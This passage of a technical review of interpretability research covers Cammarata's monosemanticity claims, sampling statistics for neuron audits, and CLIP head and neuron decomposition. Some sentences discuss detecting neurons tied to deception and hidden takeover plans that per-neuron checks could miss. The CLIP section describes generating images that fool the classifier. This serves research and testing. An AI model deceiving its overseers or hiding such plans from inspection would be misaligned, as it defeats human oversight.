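Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, then replaced the workers with an automatic score that requires no human answers and correlates well with the answers people had already given. According to Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a page of interactive charts for the study, the score reproduces the workers' ranking of the models. People then need to judge only a few hundred units, and a program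 whose scores match their judgments can score the rest. But the score was checked against the workers' answers on a task that a unit responding to both cats and cars could pass.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on both the curve detectors and OpenAI's survey of GPT-2 XL, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026. Its main claim is that most neurons in large language models have one central job, and that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the best-known evidence against this.

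That evidence was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which is active for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a typical example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata now says that it detects V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron is also active for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. The Hindustan Times reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

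The dobermann is the most useful of these examples because its face has no V shape, so it should activate a neuron that detects animal faces and cars but not one that detects V shapes. The pool table is also evidence against the older interpretation, since it is neither an animal nor a car. Cammarata, who had studied the model for thousands of hours, said he saw the pattern in about five seconds. He also reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

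A few well-chosen photographs are much weaker evidence than Cammarata and his colleagues gathered for the curve detectors. The same methods would show how much of this neuron's activation the V shape explains. Researchers could draw plain Vs at different angles and sizes, and compare the activations with those for photographs of cats and cars in which the V is hidden or blunted. If a plain V produced only a weak response, the neuron would depend on something more specific to cats and cars. Cammarata came somewhat closer to that view when he revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revision says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both.

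### Recursive generalization and superposition

Cammarata calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that has learned one pattern extends to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. His example, quoted on the blog thezvi, is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

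Under superposition, two meanings share a neuron because they seldom appear together and so rarely interfere, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because the network treats them as similar. Researchers can test these explanations on saved copies of the model from earlier in training. If the neuron grew by branching, it should respond to "iy" first and to the longer phrases later, with "diy" as the link. If the network packed unrelated features together to save space, the meanings could appear in any order, and there is no reason to expect a link.

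Cammarata does not claim that branching explains everything. He lists five possible reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic:

- The tools for examining it are poor.
- People drew a poor explanation from what the tools showed.
- The network itself learned badly, because of its design or its training data.
- The neuron branched out to related meanings.
- The network packed unrelated features together.

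One neuron in a frontier language model shows how hard it can be to tell an arbitrary mix of inputs from a single pattern in different forms. It was mostly active on "pr", but also on some web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and on some Bengali text. Cammarata at first thought the neuron really did respond to an arbitrary mix. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". A reader who could not decode Base64 or read Bengali would not have seen this from a list of excerpts.

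Shared spelling causes a similar confusion. A neuron that is active on "bank" in articles about finance and in descriptions of rivers seems to combine two unrelated concepts, although it may only be detecting the word. Nothing has to be packed together for this to happen. The "trainers" feature that Heap and colleagues found in a network with random weights was of this kind. Replacing the word with others of the same meaning separates the two cases:

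| Text | Neuron for the word "bank" | Neuron for both finance and rivers |
|---|---|---|
| The bank raised its rates | active | active |
| We sat on the river bank | active | active |
| The lender raised its rates | inactive | active |
| We sat by the stream | inactive | active |

Any study that counts shared neurons as evidence of superposition needs a check like this, because ambiguous words are an obvious place to look for neurons with two meanings.

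Other neurons are harder to explain away. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata could attribute this to bad learning. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on his work in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he thinks that small models and poor architectures misled researchers in the early 2020s. That explanation would limit his claim to large, well-trained models. It would also make the claim harder to refute, because anyone could blame bad learning or bad tools when a neuron fits no single description.

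A neuron can have one meaning that nobody recognises. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a system, whose examples might look unrelated to a researcher who knows little thermodynamics. But people can also find a theme that isn't there. Hyperdimensional describes an invented neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and offers the explanation that Italy manufactures all of them. With enough ingenuity, a person or a language model can find something in common among almost any six things. To check the Italian theory, a researcher would have to test it on examples that weren't used to form it, such as Italian cheese and Spanish tiles.

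### Counting neurons with one main job

To estimate how common such neurons are, Cammarata also drew 500 neurons at random from GPT-2 XL and, working with current AI tools, judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and has promised a companion paper with the details.

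News reports set these figures beside the 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 survey of GPT-2 XL, which makes progress look enormous. The three numbers measure different things:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | roughly 90% |
| What was counted | all 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | neuron poles |
| Condition | the description accounts for about half of the variance in activations | one main meaning | one main job, with small related offshoots allowed |
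| Judge | GPT-4, by simulating activations | Cammarata with AI tools | Cammarata with AI tools |

A neuron can meet the newer condition and fail the older one. For example, a neuron might be active only on deadlines, but much more strongly on some than on others for reasons nobody has worked out. It has one main meaning, but if predictions from the description "deadlines" correlate with its real activations at 0.5, the description accounts for only 25% of the variance, and the neuron would not be among the 1.7%. A neuron that responds to deadlines and to pizza would fail the newer condition because it has two unrelated meanings, but the description "deadlines, or pizza" could predict its activations well enough for it to pass the 2023 test.

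The tools also differed, and in 2023 a failure by either the explainer or the simulator lowered the score. Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from changes in the condition, the judge and the tools, not in the neurons. The two figures alone don't show how much each change contributed. Scoring new descriptions of the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method would show how much of the rise came from better descriptions.

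The 70% and 90% figures are also hard to compare because they use different units. The 90% counts poles, where a pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can be strongly active in both directions, so its 1.6 million neurons have about 3.3 million poles. If 10% of the poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. The other 80% to 90% of neurons would have a single main job at each pole, but the two jobs may differ because the audit counts each pole separately. GPT-2 XL uses an activation function that hardly goes below zero, so its neurons effectively have only one pole.

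The largest uncertainty is what counts as one job. Liu and colleagues treat the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K groups, each with its own concept. For the neuron that detects "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", K could be 3, or 1 if all three belong to the same job. The neurons they studied in a smaller Qwen model averaged more than two descriptions each under this grouping. Cammarata's 90% does not necessarily contradict this, because he would count related descriptions as a single job with offshoots. He argues that we should group a neuron's two or three meanings because the network itself treats them as similar. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen figures depend on where the audit set its thresholds.

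### What a sample of 500 can establish

If 70% of the sample had one main meaning, that is 350 neurons out of 500. For a share p in a random sample of n neurons, the standard error is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ] = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

The 95% margin is about twice this, or 4 percentage points. The share for the whole model is therefore probably between 66% and 74%, or about 203,000 to 227,000 neurons. The size of the model hardly affects the margin, so 500 neurons from Qwen3-32B would give almost the same one. At one hour per neuron, 500 neurons would take one person three months, compared with 154 years for all of GPT-2 XL.

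Random samples are much weaker evidence that a kind of neuron is absent. Suppose a researcher examines 500 neurons and finds none that is dangerous or impossible to explain. If a share q of all neurons were of that kind, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is about 0.6%. So at 95% confidence, up to about 0.6% of the model's neurons could still be of that kind, or about 1,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL and 9,800 in Qwen3-32B.

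| Neurons sampled | Margin for a share of 70% | Bad neurons still possible in GPT-2 XL if the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 13 points | 17,900 |
| 500 | ± 4 points | 1,800 |
| 2,000 | ± 2 points | 460 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.9 points | 92 |

A random sample is also a poor way to find a particular neuron. If ten neurons in GPT-2 XL were involved in deception, a random sample of 500 would have only a 1.6% chance of including any of them. A researcher looking for such neurons needs to survey every neuron, or start from the behaviour and work back to the neurons responsible.

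All of these margins assume that the judge is always right, but a small sample is seldom the largest source of error. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 95% of the neurons that have one meaning, but also accepts 60% of those that don't. If the true share were 29%, the judge would report 70%, because 0.95 × 0.29 + 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.70. Examining more neurons would narrow the margin around 70% without bringing the figure closer to 29%.

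An acceptance rate of 60% is plausible. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators the top sentences for random directions in BERT, both found a pattern in 82% of cases. A control for Cammarata's count could mix random directions in with the sampled neurons and have people judge them all without knowing which are which. If 70% of neurons and 20% of random directions appeared to have one main meaning, that would be strong evidence that neurons differ from random directions. If the figures were 70% and 65%, the count would mostly measure how readily people see patterns.

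### Reactions from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's own examples still look polysemantic to him. The neuron's growth from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows why people can accept the same facts and still disagree. A shared history explains how the neuron came to respond to both, but it doesn't help someone who sees the neuron activate tell which one is in the text.

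Cammarata's partial answer is that counting meanings may be the wrong approach. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, he says he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, but now thinks of them as control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. On this view, a neuron often opens or closes the way to some region of the network, and researchers should ask what it lets through. This shifts attention from a neuron's inputs to its effects, where automatic descriptions have been weakest. The 70% and 90% figures also matter less, because they count main meanings and don't measure how well anyone understands what the neurons let through.

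Enthusiasm for the essay came largely from people outside interpretability research. One commenter quoted by thezvi said that OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers called the work fine. thezvi considers the contribution solid but overstated in some ways. Some of the overstatement came from readers. *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, notes that the essay separates its observations from its proposed explanations and its speculation, and does not claim to explain every mixed neuron in every model.

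### From single neurons to a whole map

Cammarata's most ambitious claim is that describing a whole network may be easier than describing only the parts that matter most for safety. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer limits what the neighbouring answers can be. He also thinks that larger models help, because their neurons are more specific and so easier to recognise. He describes one that tracks the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. In his view, a researcher who looked only for "deception" would be extracting a vague concept from many unexplained neurons, but with a full description of the network, they could see the more specific parts that make up deceptive behaviour.

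This is plausible if most neurons do have one job. The weight between two neurons then represents one relation, rather than the 25 that Olah and colleagues counted for two neurons with five meanings each, and a wrong description of either neuron is more likely to be inconsistent with the weight. The number of possible connections is still a problem, because any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of 64 layers, which makes about 1.3 trillion such pairs. Cammarata himself says it is highly speculative that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

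Independent evidence suggests that neurons are reasonable parts to build a map from. Arora and colleagues traced circuits, the groups of units that produce a particular behaviour, and compared neurons with SAE features as the units. Many researchers had assumed that they needed an SAE to get circuits small enough to study. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and built a complete method for finding the neurons that cause a given behaviour. This supports Cammarata's view that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them. It doesn't confirm his counts, because the study didn't test whether each neuron has one meaning, and a neuron can play a clear part in one circuit and a quite different part in another.

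A map of neurons can also miss features that have no neuron of their own, such as the extra curve features that *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes. Every neuron in a random sample from InceptionV1 could have had a clear interpretation without the sample revealing these features.

Nanda raises a more serious form of the same problem. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. For example, a neuron that represents pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Judging neurons one at a time would not reveal this, even if each was well understood, and GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons to check.

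## How CLIP's parts are described in words

Most of the methods described so far need a person or a second model to look at a unit's examples and describe what they have in common. With CLIP, a program can instead look up which texts lie closest to a component's contribution in the shared image-text space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt labelled attention heads this way in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), then extended the approach to neurons in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. Neither study required training a new model, and the neuron experiments all ran on a single GPU.

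### A sum over layers, heads and patches

In addition to the tokens for an image's patches, CLIP's vision transformer has a class token, which starts out the same for every image. Attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token. After the last layer, a projection matrix P maps the class token's vector into the shared image-text space, and the result is CLIP's representation of the image. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the representation is a sum:

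M(I) = P z₀ + (P A₁ + … + P A_L) + (P F₁ + … + P F_L)

Here z₀ is the class token's starting vector, A₁ is what the first attention layer adds to the class token for image I, F₁ is what the first MLP layer adds, and L is the number of layers. The model rescales the final vector before projecting it, and the researchers fold each image's scale into P.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated them in three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They used each model as a classifier that compares an ImageNet photograph with the names of all the categories and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the photograph's.

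| Model | Accuracy when intact | Accuracy without the MLPs' direct effects |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

The early attention layers had little direct effect either. Replacing the direct effects of all but the last four layers with their averages hardly changed accuracy, but also replacing those of the last four reduced it drastically. In ViT-L, nearly all of the direct effect comes from 64 of the model's 384 heads. The rest of the model still matters because these heads work on vectors that the earlier layers build.

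An attention layer's contribution is itself a sum, with one term for each head and token:

c = a · P W z

In this formula, z is the vector of one token as it enters the layer, a is the weight the head gives to that token, and W is a fixed matrix that turns the token's vector into what the head adds to the class token. Summing these terms over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing them over all layers and heads instead gives that of one patch.

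The contributions of patches show which parts of an image make CLIP match it to a text. A researcher takes the dot product of each patch's contribution with the vector for "an image of a dog", and the patches with high values should cover the dog. On 4,276 photographs with known outlines, this method correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as inside or outside the outline, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods. Contributions can also be split by head and patch at once. For one head that tracks places, the text that best fitted one photograph was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible were those showing the Eiffel Tower.

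### Labelling heads with TextSpan

A head's contribution is a different vector for every image. The algorithm TextSpan looks for a short list of texts whose directions account for as much as possible of the variation among these vectors. No formula gives the best list, so TextSpan chooses one text at a time:

```
C = the head's contributions, one row per image
R = the vectors of the candidate texts, one row per text,
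    projected onto the space that the rows of C span
labels = empty list;  rebuilt = all zeros

repeat m times:
    for each text j:
        score[j] = variance, over all images k, of C[k] · R[j]
    best = the text with the highest score
    add best to labels
    u = R[best] divided by its length
    for each image k:
        rebuilt[k] = rebuilt[k] + (C[k] · u) u
        C[k] = C[k] − (C[k] · u) u
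    for each text j:
        R[j] = R[j] − (R[j] · u) u
```

Suppose a head's contributions for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the candidate texts are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.95, 0.31) and "striped" at (0, 1). The contributions have a variance of 9 along "red", 8.2 along "crimson" and 1 along "striped", so TextSpan chooses "red" first. It then sets the first coordinate of every contribution and text to zero. This leaves "crimson" at (0, 0.31) with a variance of only 0.1, so TextSpan chooses "striped" next. Without the removal step, the list would fill up with near-synonyms.

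Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 late heads of ViT-L. Many of the lists had an obvious theme, and some did not:

| Layer and head | Role | First three texts |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | shapes | a semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| 23, head 10 | counting | six subjects; four people; the number 3 |
| 22, head 8 | letters | the letter V; the letter F; the letter D |
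| 21, head 11 | places | the Arizona desert; Alberta, Canada; Rio de Janeiro |
| 22, head 11 | colours | charcoal gray; sepia-toned photograph; white backdrop |
| 20, head 10 | unclear | a bowl; a bottle; nostalgic pathways |
| 22, head 9 | unclear | food; soap bubbles; a music performance |

The letter head is interesting because printed words can mislead CLIP, as the "trash" experiment on its ResNet version showed. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also reports letter-reading heads in late layers.

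A list may be unclear because the head has no coherent role, or has one only in combination with other heads. The right description may also be missing from the candidate texts, in which case TextSpan still returns the best of those available. ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 candidates, and the researchers asked it for more of certain kinds, such as colours and letters, after seeing that these came up, so the pool best covers properties they had already noticed.

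In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) counted the clear heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. ChatGPT proposed a label for each head from its first five texts, and the researchers checked by hand how many of the five fitted. The share of heads with at least three fitting texts ranged from 14.5% in one small model to 56.2% (about 36 of 64 heads) in a ViT-L trained on the same data as Gandelsman and colleagues' model. This standard is lenient. One head labelled "material" meets it, although its list also includes night-time lighting and a photo of food.

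### Testing the head labels

To check all the lists at once, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with the version rebuilt from its texts, and every other term with its average. With 60 texts per head, accuracy was 72.8%, close to the intact model's 75.3%.

This result is less impressive than it looks because each head in ViT-L passes its information through only 64 numbers. The head's contributions therefore vary in about 64 dimensions, although the researchers write them as vectors of 768 numbers, and 60 independent directions of almost any kind would preserve most of that variation. A better sign is that ChatGPT's sentences gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60. But the test covers all 60 texts, while a reader usually judges the head by the first five.

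A head needs more than one text to describe it. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) examined each head's first principal component, the direction along which its contributions vary most. In late layers, this direction accounted for only about 10% of the variance. For some heads it led to nearly the same descriptions as TextSpan, but for others the role seemed to be spread over several directions. The paper also showed that TextSpan closely resembles an older signal-processing algorithm, which *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) later applied to the heads of language models.

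The labels also helped predict which heads to remove to make CLIP rely less on an image's background. The Waterbirds dataset contains composite pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. Classifiers tend to rely on the background, so they do badly on a water bird in a forest. Gandelsman and colleagues used the lists to pick out the heads that seemed to track places, mean-ablated them, and measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. As a control, they removed ten random heads and kept the best result from five tries.

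| Model | Intact | Place heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

This is better evidence than the rebuilding test because researchers used the descriptions to choose which heads to remove, and removing them had the effect the descriptions suggested. The control matters because removing random heads also helped in two of the models. Removing a head can help for reasons unrelated to its label. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing one problematic head improved CLIP's average recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%.

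In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested whether heads with consistent lists matter more to a model's performance. They counted each of a head's five texts as fitting its label only if three language models all classed it as fitting. They then switched off either the heads with five fitting texts or those with at most one. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, fell from 78.1% to 63.9% without the consistent heads, but only to 76.4% without the inconsistent ones. Removing the same number of random heads also lowered accuracy less than removing the consistent ones. The pattern was much weaker in the larger models, and on CIFAR-10 it was reversed in a ViT-B-16 trained on different data. Heads with inconsistent lists are therefore usually less important, but researchers can't safely ignore them.

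### Why neurons needed a different method

The heads are only a small part of CLIP. The smaller ViT-B-32, which the neuron study used most, has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, with 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers. That is too many neurons for anyone to identify their roles by reading lists.

Besides the number of neurons, another obstacle was that TextSpan works on direct effects, and the MLPs' direct effects are nearly the same for every image, so they contain almost nothing to describe. A neuron's indirect effect can be measured by mean-ablating it, but this can understate the neuron's role because many neurons carry similar information and later layers can make up for a missing one. For example, if several neurons signal snow, removing one may barely change the output even though the intact model was using it.

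Gandelsman and colleagues therefore chose an intermediate measure, the second-order effect. This is a neuron's contribution to the output through later attention heads, with the rest of the model unchanged.

### Deriving the second-order effect

The derivation combines two sums. On token i, a neuron with activation pᵢ adds the vector pᵢw to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's fixed output vector. A later head then adds aᵢWzᵢ to the class token for each token i. The neuron's contribution pᵢw is one part of zᵢ, and multiplying by W keeps the parts separate, so the neuron's share of what the head adds is aᵢpᵢWw. Projecting this into the shared space, and adding up over all tokens i, heads h and later layers l′, gives

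φ(I) = Σ_l′ Σ_h Σᵢ (pᵢ · aᵢ) × (P W w)

The weight aᵢ and the matrix W differ for each head and layer. The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector that doesn't. In ViT-B-32, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, two attention layers of 12 heads each come after layer 9. The second-order effect of a layer 9 neuron is therefore a mixture of the same 24 vectors for every image, and only the proportions change.

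Suppose the neuron's activations are 2 and 1 on two patches and zero elsewhere. One later head gives these patches weights of 0.5 and 0.1, so it passes on 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1 times its vector, v₁. Another head, with weights of 0.1 and 0.6, passes on 0.8 times a different vector, v₂. If all other heads give the two patches zero weight, the second-order effect is 1.1v₁ + 0.8v₂. The full formula also includes the model's rescaling steps, which mostly add constants.

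The neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. For layer 9, the researchers replaced the effects of all the neurons at once with their averages, using each of the two measures:

| Effect | ImageNet accuracy after replacement | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
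| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The lower accuracy in the second row means that the second-order measure captures much more of what the layer contributes, and it is a better guide to how the intact model uses these neurons. The 29.6% comes from subtracting the neurons' contributions from a finished calculation, so it does not predict how accurate CLIP would be if the neurons stopped working. The first row is a better guide to that, because later layers could respond to the change in that experiment.

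Each neuron's effect was also significant for fewer than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when Gandelsman and colleagues kept a neuron's effect only on the images where it was large and used its average everywhere else. A neuron's top images are therefore less misleading here than they were for CLIP's Ghana neuron, whose more common, weaker responses had a different meaning. But a weak response could still matter for something ImageNet's categories don't test.

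### One direction per neuron

The larger share of variance in the second-order row makes description easier. Since one direction accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's effect, the researchers approximate the whole effect as

φ(I) ≈ x(I) r + b

The vector r is the first principal component, calculated from the images where the effect is largest. The number x(I) is how far the effect for image I extends along r, and b is the neuron's average effect. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation caused a negligible drop in accuracy.

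Two things may explain why the model loses so little when half the variance is gone. The test replaces about 3,000 neurons' effects at once, and their errors may partly cancel in the sum. Category names also depend on only some of the directions in the space. The approximation can therefore work well for a whole layer while leaving out much of what an individual neuron does.

Using one direction per neuron also works less well in a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, tested it on the last convolutional layer, which is followed by a single attention layer. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9% with one direction per neuron, and reached only 70.0% with four. They then treated each pair of a neuron and an attention head as a separate unit. One direction per pair gave the full 70.7%. This follows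 from the algebra, because each pair has only one fixed vector.

### Writing a direction as a sum of texts

The direction r lies in the shared space, so a program can try to write it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

The texts come from a large pool, and only m of them may have a weight other than zero. To choose them, the researchers used orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that repeats three steps:

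1. Find the text whose vector has the largest dot product, positive or negative, with the part of r that is still unexplained.
2. Add it to the list and recalculate the weights of all the texts chosen so far, to bring their sum as close to r as possible.
3. Subtract the new sum from r to get the part that remains unexplained.

Let r be (1.1, 0.8), with "yacht" at (1, 0), "cabriolet" at (0.6, 0.8) and "snow" at (0, 1). Their dot products with r are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.8, so the algorithm starts with "cabriolet" at a weight of 1.3. Subtracting this from r leaves (0.32, −0.24), which matches "yacht" best. When the algorithm recalculates both weights, "cabriolet" falls to 1 and "yacht" gets 0.5, and the weighted sum is exactly r. TextSpan solves a similar problem for heads, but it has to fit the vectors for all the images at once rather than the single direction of a neuron.

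The researchers used pools of 10,000 and 30,000 common English words, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's categories. These are some of the results for layer 9, with the most heavily weighted texts from two of the pools:

| Neuron | Image descriptions | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather | snowy; frost; closings; advent |
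| 2137 | a lime garnish; candies in glass containers | refreshments; gelatin; sour; cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | a stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a Bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome; yacht; cirrus; cabriolet |

Neuron 4 is clearly about winter. Neuron 2914 is polysemantic, and the images where it has the largest effects include both cars and boats. The top 50 images for these neurons also show concepts missing from the four texts that the study prints for each neuron.

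Accuracy came close to the original only with about 128 texts per neuron, so a reader who sees four texts sees about 3% of the description. The other 124 have smaller weights, but together they are needed to rebuild the direction.

Even the full list is not strong evidence that the texts describe the neuron. ViT-B-32's shared space has 512 dimensions. If 30,000 words pointed in random directions in that space, the best match for an arbitrary direction would account for about 3% of its squared length, and 128 words chosen one after another would account for about 99%. Real words are less evenly spread and would fit less well, but a long list can still fit a direction that means nothing. Full descriptions gave higher accuracy than single words when the lists were short, but this advantage disappeared as the lists grew. Comparing the accuracy of short lists for real neurons and for random directions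 would help.

The signs of the weights are also hard to interpret. For neuron 974, a photograph taken during a race has a negative weight in one pool, while "runners" and "races" have positive weights in the other. Because the algorithm fits all the weights together, a text may have a negative weight only to correct for an overlap with other texts on the list. A negative weight therefore doesn't reliably mean that the neuron signals the absence of something.

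Describing each pair of a neuron and an attention head separately can make the texts clearer. In Bu and Gandelsman's ResNet model, the images with the largest effects for one neuron showed routers, but the texts printed for it were "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond". When the neuron was paired with one of the heads, the first text was "routers". Another neuron responded to butterflies in general, and one of its pairs responded to clothing with butterflies on it. The pairs were still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman found that far more pairs than neurons had top images that closely resembled each other, but there are also many more pairs in total, which means more units to describe.

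### Misleading images as a test of the descriptions

A polysemantic neuron suggests a way to fool the model. If the neurons that push CLIP towards "deer" also respond to some unrelated object, then adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP answer "deer". Gandelsman and colleagues automated this idea:

1. Subtract the text vector for "dog" from the one for "deer", and find the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions are most closely aligned with the difference, positively or negatively.
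2. Score every word by its weight in those neurons' lists, giving more influence to the neurons that matter most to the choice, and take the top 25 words.
3. Have a language model write image descriptions that combine these words with a dog and never mention deer.
4. Generate 100 images from the descriptions, and count how many CLIP classifies as a deer when it has to choose between the two.

The researchers removed by hand any images that contained the wrong animal or lacked the right one, and ran each test three times. For comparison, they repeated the process with 100 random neurons, with directions based on indirect effects, and with words chosen only because their text vectors resembled the difference between the two category names. The figures are the average numbers of misleading images out of 100:

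| Image shows | CLIP's answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog | deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird | frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship | truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship | automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order descriptions did best on every task. They clearly contain information about the model that the other methods miss, since similar words alone never produced a ship that CLIP took for a truck. The size of their advantage is less certain because each task had only three runs, and the results for birds and frogs varied by 4.5 images between runs, more than the gap to the next-best method. Most images failed to mislead CLIP, although some of those failures may come from the language model or the image generator rather than the descriptions.

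Unlike the rebuilding test, this experiment uses the words to make new images and checks a prediction about CLIP's answers. Because it pools the lists of 100 neurons, it shows that the descriptions are informative as a group, but not whether the list for any particular neuron is right.

The researchers also used the neurons to outline objects. They chose the 200 neurons whose directions had the largest dot products, positive or negative, with the vector for a category name, and averaged their activations on each patch. This correctly classified 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the earlier method based on patch contributions. The improvement is small, but the new outlines covered more of each object, while the old ones tended to highlight a few distinctive parts. This result supports the claim that r carries information about what a neuron responds to. It does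 not test the lists of texts, because the program compares r directly with the category name without using them.

A third use of the word lists is to describe a single photograph. For each photograph, the researchers took the 29 to 59 neurons in layer 9 with unusually large effects and added up the weights of the words in their lists. In the examples shown, the highest-weighted words matched the objects and settings in the photographs. Surprisingly, the highest-weighted word for each photograph came from only one or two neurons' lists, rather than from many lists that shared it.

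### Effects that the method leaves out

The second-order formula treats the attention weights as fixed. Gandelsman and colleagues did not study how a neuron can also change those weights, by altering the queries and keys that determine which tokens a later head attends to. Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a small set of neurons in CLIP and other vision transformers creates a few tokens with extremely large values, which distort attention across the image. A list of texts for such a neuron would describe what it adds to the output but not its main effect.

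The formula also omits any route through later MLP layers, so it misses any influence that one neuron has on another. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that this may have made their misleading images less effective. A neuron that responds to dogs might normally push CLIP towards "frog", but stay inactive when another neuron is already pushing that way. Their lists would not reveal this dependence because they describe each neuron separately.

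Both methods also depend on CLIP's shared image-text space, which other vision transformers lack. However, in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian (2024) used linear maps to carry the contributions of those models' components into CLIP's space.

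## Applying the CLIP methods to other vision transformers

Most vision transformers lack the text encoder that let Gandelsman and colleagues label CLIP's heads. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, while DINO and DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images.

Each head's contribution is also harder to work out in some of these models. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, and MaxViT combines two kinds of attention with convolutional layers, so the sum over layers, heads and patches used for CLIP doesn't directly apply to them.

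### Earlier ways to borrow CLIP's words

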